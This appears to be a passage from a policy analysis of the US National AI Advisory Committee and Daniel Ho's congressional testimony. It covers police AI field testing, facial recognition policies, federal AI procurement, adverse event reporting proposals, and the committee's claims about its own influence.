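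Testing also has operational risks. If a tool might produce a valuable lead, withholding it from a control group could leave a crime unsolved. According to the draft, this might be unethical. A staggered rollout partly addresses the problem because every precinct eventually gets the tool. In its roadmap, the subcommittee also warned that overly strict limits on AI could push police toward interrogations and consent-based searches, which can be worse for civil liberties.

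### An example: face recognition

If a federal police force wanted to buy software that identifies suspects from camera footage, it would first record how its detectives identify people now and publish a plan for testing the software. It might give the software to some offices several months before others, check each match against later evidence, and compare false matches across racial groups. It would publish the results whether or not it kept the software.

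If the force went ahead, it would write and publish a use policy. The policy might allow searches only for violent felonies, require a supervisor's approval and state whether a match could help justify an arrest or a warrant. The force would list the software in the inventory even though any company can buy it. It could withhold details that would endanger an investigation, but it would have to disclose that it uses face recognition.

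Each year the agency would then report the number of searches by type of offense, source of the image (such as a phone or a public camera) and role of the person searching. If the policy allowed only violent felonies and the report showed 200 searches for shoplifters, anyone could see the mismatch. Bak called this a "gut check" on whether agencies follow their own policies.

The yearly report still wouldn't have to include false matches or wrongful arrests, so the public might not learn of errors after the first test unless the department tested again. A department like Miami's, with about 40 searches a year, would also have too few cases to compare error rates between groups, which is a good argument for tests across several sites.

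OMB's guidance binds only federal agencies, so a city police department would not have to follow it. The subcommittee also began work on advice about face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Police use of facial recognition technology subject of upcoming public NIST meeting* (2024), the subcommittee described faster and more accurate identification as a benefit in its discussion draft but warned that "unrestrained use" could draw more people into investigations. The committee's published papers in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list from January 2025, include neither a final version of this advice nor a proposal for statewide collections of body-camera footage that the subcommittee had approved in April 2024.

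### How agencies buy AI

Outside policing, the committee paid particular attention to AI purchasing, because federal agencies get more than half of their AI from commercial vendors. NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023) put federal spending on AI contracts at $3.3 billion in 2022, about two and a half times the 2017 figure. The committee recommended that every agency make AI purchasing a priority and include it in its presidential transition plans.

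The paper identifies two main obstacles. The government's purchasing rules date from 1984 and suit products that an agency can specify in advance, but AI often needs adjustment after work begins. Many purchasing officials also know too little about AI to spot misleading claims. The committee suggested about a dozen remedies that existing law allowed. These included smaller contracts with several vendors, to avoid dependence on one, and terms that let the agency set its evaluation methods after the project starts. The committee also suggested "in-domain" evaluation, or testing a product on the agency's own task. This is the same idea as field testing, and NAIAC endorsed it almost a year before the policing paper.

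By May 2024 the committee had concluded that existing law was not enough. It called for more flexible purchasing powers, with "procurement innovation labs" to help agencies use them. Its model was the Defense Department's Tradewind program, which buys AI through agreements exempt from the usual purchasing rules and typically awards contracts for prototypes within 30 to 60 days. NAIAC acknowledged that such agreements can lack protections for taxpayers and are less transparent, but argued that a lab would make oversight easier by documenting each purchase.

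The evidence for new procurement powers is fairly thin. A fast award doesn't show that the product worked. The committee itself said that officials already avoid using the flexibility they have because they fear legal challenges and blame for wasted money. William Roberts, a procurement specialist whom the committee quoted, had told the Senate that very few offices would use new powers without better training. Training therefore seems more urgent than new powers.

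### Data for detecting discrimination

An agency that doesn't record race or sex can't easily tell whether its software treats groups differently, but collecting that data creates a privacy risk. The committee addressed this conflict in a May 2024 recommendation, *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government*. The recommendation mattered for the committee's earlier advice because an agency can't enforce a rule against algorithmic discrimination if it can't measure the discrimination.

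Ho co-chaired the Safety, Trust, and Rights working group, and NAIAC listed the subject among that group's topics, so he probably had more influence on this paper than on any of the policing recommendations.

In its field testing paper, the subcommittee advised comparing error rates across demographic groups but conceded that police can't always collect accurate information on religion or sexual orientation. Some units of analysis, such as cars, have no demographics of their own. If a tool selects cars for inspection, researchers must decide whether to record the race of the driver, the owner or everyone inside, and the choice could change the result. In the July draft, the subcommittee also cautioned that a disparity doesn't by itself prove discrimination, because other factors may explain it.

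### Which rules took effect

Real-world testing became a federal requirement before NAIAC adopted its field testing advice, so the committee can't take credit for the basic rule. OMB's March 2024 memorandum did not include yearly usage reports, as the committee pointed out when it recommended them two months later. NAIAC's May 2024 list of government actions that matched its advice includes none tied to the subcommittee's proposals, but the earliest of those were only three months old.

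OMB replaced the March 2024 memorandum in April 2025, so the testing provisions that the subcommittee had built on lasted about a year. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, calls for open data formats and software interfaces, which would help reduce the dependence on single vendors that NAIAC had warned about. According to the trade publication Police1, the two 2025 memoranda require testing and evaluation, as well as continued monitoring of vendors.

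The inventory requirement still applies in 2026, but the 3,611 uses reported for 2025 don't show how much the police agencies still leave out. Checking that would require comparing their entries with independent evidence of the tools they use, as the subcommittee did with GAO's findings on face recognition.

AI rules for local police depend mostly on the states. Police1 reported that 45 states and territories considered AI bills in 2024, and at least ten passed laws to assess or regulate government use of AI. It also quoted a police technology panelist who expected federal regulation to "continue to be absent". The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department*, which draws on dozens of agencies, reports that 61% of them had a person or committee in charge of AI, but 44% had given no one AI-specific training.

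## Ho's own statements and the committee's results

On December 6, 2023, Ho testified before a House subcommittee examining Executive Order 14110 and OMB's draft guidance on how agencies should use AI. Much of what he said about leadership and talent matched the committee's advice. But he wanted a legal duty to report harm from AI, while a few weeks earlier the committee had recommended only a pilot reporting system.

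### Six recommendations to Congress

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Ho (2023) listed NAIAC among his affiliations but stated that his views were "provided in an individual capacity". That April, NAIAC's chair, Miriam Vogel, had likewise said at Brookings, a Washington think tank, that members were appointed as individuals (Brookings, 2023).

Ho considered the executive order an important step that agencies could not complete without Congress. He counted about 150 requirements in it, and his compliance study had found that agencies carried out earlier AI orders inconsistently. He made six recommendations:

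1. Support the order's new leadership posts, including the agencies' Chief AI Officers. They would need enough money and flexibility to make long-term plans.
2. Train more AI experts and create routes into public service, which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter. Ho's model was the veterans' hospital system, which brought in medical students and faculty when millions of soldiers came home after the Second World War.
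3. Require the reporting of harms from AI.
4. Do not restrict the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, to companies with a license.
5. Fund NIST and other agencies, and pass the CREATE AI Act. The Act would authorize about $400 million a year for six years for the National AI Research Resource, which the committee had also endorsed. Ho pointed out that Amazon had just put $4 billion into a single company.
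6. Match the safeguards on government AI to the risk of each use.

The fourth and sixth are the most distinctively Ho's. In the licensing debate, some people wanted only a few well-equipped companies to build the most capable models. Ho told Congress that this would impede safety research, concentrate power and leave the government knowing even less than industry. This is a good argument against a license that only a few companies could get, but it's less convincing against checking a dangerous model before release, because reports of harm arrive only once people are using the model.

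On safeguards, Ho objected to OMB's proposal to let everyone opt out of AI and have a human review their case. The Postal Service has long used AI to read handwritten zip codes, and an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. He added that humans also make mistakes, and that 44% of denials of SNAP food benefits are inaccurate. Human review can therefore be a poor safeguard, but the figure doesn't show that software would do better. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who testified alongside Ho, proposed a more useful test. Before adopting an AI system, an agency would check whether it works better than spending the same money to improve the existing process.

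### Questions from the subcommittee

The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked Ho whether agencies would meet the order's deadlines. He didn't predict whether they would, according to the hearing transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). He said the administration had learned from the weak points of earlier orders, especially by defining terms clearly and putting people in charge at each agency. But he thought oversight and a supply of talent would still be necessary.

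Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, asked whether a Chief AI Officer should report to the agency's chief information officer. Ho answered that it depended on the information officer's resources. Connolly, unimpressed, told him to think about it back at Stanford. Connolly recalled that 24 agencies had once had about 250 people with the title of chief information officer, and he feared the same fragmentation with AI. NAIAC had left agencies a similar choice in its Year 1 report. Ho's answer is reasonable because agencies differ so much, but it doesn't include a way for Congress to prevent the fragmentation Connolly feared.

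When asked what kept him up at night, Ho replied, "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI." He proposed mandatory reporting to try to fix part of that problem.

### Two versions of adverse event reporting

In November 2023 the committee recommended that the government pilot an adverse event reporting system for AI. Such systems collect reports of harm or failure after a product is in use, and the US already has them for drugs, medical devices and cybersecurity. In its summary, the committee wrote that the AI system "would allow developers, deployers, and users to report" harmful events. A deployer is an organization that puts an AI system to use, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications.

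Ho asked Congress for a system that "requires parties to disclose AI harms". Two years later he worked out a more detailed version with three co-authors at Stanford. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommended starting with a narrow mandate and leaving other reports voluntary.

| | NAIAC, November 2023 | Ho, December 2023 | Gailmard and colleagues, 2025 |
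|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, deployers and users | "Parties" | Developers and downstream users |
| What they report | Harmful events after release | AI harms, such as wrongful loan denials, biased hiring and self-driving car malfunctions | Actual harms and near misses |
| Is it required? | A pilot that would allow reports | Yes | At first only for severe, narrowly defined events |
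| Who receives the reports | Federal government | Federal government | A central system run by or with government agencies |

NAIAC and Ho gave much the same reason for wanting reports. The committee wrote that the risks of advanced models were poorly understood, which made them hard to regulate. Ho said that the government lacked unbiased information and couldn't "tell fact from fiction" about harms. Neither Ho in his testimony nor the committee in its summary named the agency that would receive the reports.

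Ho mentioned in a footnote that NAIAC had formally recommended piloting a national system. The two positions are compatible, since a pilot could lead to a mandate. But readers of the footnote might assume that the committee had also endorsed compulsory reporting, although the committee's summary supports only the pilot.

Two other committee papers from the same months also favored cooperation with industry. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023) proposed a multi-agency rapid response team, modeled on cybersecurity practice, that would monitor risks and work with industry and academia. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023) suggested exploring a "safe harbor" for sharing information about adverse events. A safe harbor usually protects those who come forward from some legal consequences. It could accompany a mandate,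 but it's more important when reporting is voluntary, because companies then need a reason to take part.

### The case for and against a mandate

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that the companies with the most information have good reasons to withhold it. If reporting is voluntary, a careful company that reports every failure may look worse than a careless one that reports nothing. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* compares AI with social media, where companies did not have to monitor or report harms systematically. As a result, policymakers were largely unaware of emerging problems until there was a crisis.

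Reporting is also relatively cheap for the government because the companies do much of the work. Licensing and auditing need more expert staff, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST body set up to evaluate AI, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. Regulators also may not need new powers to act on what they learn. Gailmard and colleagues noted that the agencies responsible for medical products and car safety can already order recalls.

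Critics doubt that a broad mandate would produce useful information. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said a system should focus on critical incidents involving "very specific capabilities". He also warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits, which would make a mandate hard to pass. A representative of the nonprofit Future Society replied that reporting lowers this risk because a company can cite its record of learning from incidents as evidence that it acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that fixed the problem, but if a company reported a flaw and left it in place, the record would help the people suing it.

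Ho and his co-authors accepted part of the critics' case. They warned that broad or ambiguous requirements could discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor data, so they wanted to begin with severe events. Their position is closer to Thierer's than Ho's testimony was, although they still wanted voluntary reports of lesser harms. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a Georgetown University research center, also combines mandatory and voluntary reports and adds reports from citizens. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asked Congress for a purely voluntary national hub. The narrow mandate seems the best of these, because severe events are the most important for the government not to miss and companies would have fewer reports to file.

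Even a well-designed reporting system would miss some harms. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody involved knows something went wrong. But a job applicant rejected by a biased program sees only the rejection, and the employer may not notice the bias either. Finding it requires comparing many applicants, so two of Ho's three examples, hiring and loans, need audits as well as reports.

Raw counts can also mislead a regulator who doesn't know how often people use each tool. A tool with 100 reports from a million uses has a lower reported failure rate than one with ten from a thousand. And for an irreversible catastrophe, a report comes too late. Reports of near misses would help, if companies recognize them and pass them on.

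Congress had not passed a bill creating an adverse event reporting system for AI when Gailmard and colleagues wrote. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more capacity to respond to AI incidents and a center for sharing information about security threats. The researchers called these recommendations a positive first step that fell short of adverse event reporting.

### AI safety and existential risk

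The committee took a cautious position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In an October 2023 statement, it wrote that arguments about such risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The statement was about priorities and did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. The same month, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) covered dangers to jobs, privacy, civil liberties and global security.

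NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest of these texts and followed two expert panels held that March. The committee found that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on the model itself. A language model may work as designed and still help a criminal write phishing messages. The committee therefore wanted the AI Safety Institute to study both simple decision software and the most advanced models, and to cover immediate and long-term risks.

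The committee also found the evidence limited. About 2% of AI research dealt with safety, and 86% of the generative AI evaluations in one survey measured what systems could do, not how people interacted with them or how they affected society. The committee described the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative". But it counted preparing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as part of safety work and asked for substantial federal research funding.

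NAIAC named Ho as one of six contributors to this paper, so his connection to it is stronger than to most committee documents. The paper matches what he had told Congress. In his testimony he called the fear that ChatGPT might facilitate bioweapons one of the "more speculative" risks and contrasted it with harms that were "very real". In his written testimony he cited the Year 1 report and the adverse event recommendation, but not the existential risk statement. He clearly shared the statement's concern for present harms, but his testimony doesn't show that he endorsed its text.

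His 2025 paper gives more weight to severe risks. He and his co-authors cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as a case where a company had unpublished evidence from its own studies. They argued that the government needed a way to check such claims, which is a better response than dismissing the risk or taking a company's word for it.

### The committee's account of its impact

By May 2024, according to its short impact summary, NAIAC had heard from more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions and produced 18 recommendation papers, six sets of findings, two statements and two annual reports. NAIAC also wrote that Executive Order 14110 had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations." Its eight examples included Chief AI Officers, a White House AI Council, the hiring of AI talent and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, but not adverse event reporting.

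The order did contain these measures, and it came five months after the Year 1 report. But a committee that compares its own advice with later policy will find matches whether or not anyone in the White House relied on the advice. Showing that the advice made a difference would require drafts, internal messages or the recollections of the officials involved.

Several of the matches have other likely explanations. In the passage on the research resource that NAIAC quoted from the order, the White House credited the separate federal task force that had designed the resource. Chief AI Officers also had other prominent supporters. Lynne Parker, the founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, recommended them to a Senate committee in May 2023, along with a council where they could coordinate (Parker, 2023, *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*). The idea therefore already had support among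 people who knew the White House well.

Some matches are also loose. The committee had proposed a new university for digital public servants, but the corresponding part of the order told officials to identify priority areas for hiring. In its year-two report, the committee counted the order's emphasis on civil and worker rights as a response to a "NAIAC action", which was the joint statement by the four members who thought the committee had said too little about rights.

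The AI Safety Institute is the weakest example. NIST launched the institute in November 2023, and the committee's recommendation to set it up within NIST is dated December. NAIAC later said that the White House had implemented the recommendation. Members may have given the same advice informally before the launch, but the published recommendation came too late to have caused the decision.

Ho's answer to Mace about the executive order was more modest. He said the administration had learned from the failings of earlier orders, which his own compliance study had helped document, and he didn't credit the committee. This was Ho's reading of the order, and he had an interest in the study's success, but he named specific improvements, such as clearer definitions, that correspond to problems the study had found.

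### Advice for the second Trump administration

In January 2025 the committee prepared a draft report for the incoming administration. It presented its proposals as a continuation of Donald Trump's first-term policies and cited his executive orders of 2019 and 2020, the two that Ho's compliance study had examined. The committee also credited Trump with signing the law that created it, in December 2019, but Congress enacted that law over his veto in January 2021.

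The draft has ten focus areas: the workforce, public awareness, education, science, health, government, small business, AI governance, AI for the American people, and law enforcement. Five broader priorities run through them, including competitiveness, government capacity and American leadership in AI governance. The main proposals included:

- a national AI literacy campaign and a summit with state and local officials on AI and work
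- a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office
- shared testing standards for the AI that agencies use, modeled on FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services
- more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute
- a task force to help small businesses and nonprofits use AI

The request for staff at the National AI Initiative Office was almost two years old by then, which suggests the earlier advice had not solved the problem. The law enforcement section had moved away from police disclosure, and its main proposal was now a White House task force to protect Americans from AI-enabled threats to their digital safety. Adverse event reporting was not among the main proposals either.

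The committee voted for the draft soon after the inauguration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). Vogel called it the start of a dialogue with the new administration. FedScoop wrote that it was unclear how receptive Trump would be, and that some links on the committee's website, including the one to members' biographies, now led to the White House's home page. NIST kept a list of the committee's publications with links to copies saved by the Internet Archive.

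The committee's vote did not bind the administration. The AI Safety Institute did survive under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but in 2025 Gailmard and colleagues still described it as underfunded and understaffed.

Ho's term was due to end that April unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it. He has continued to work on government AI since then. Stanford's page for *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony* lists two policy briefs he co-wrote in 2026. The September brief covers using language models to find discriminatory provisions in local laws, and the November brief explains how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.
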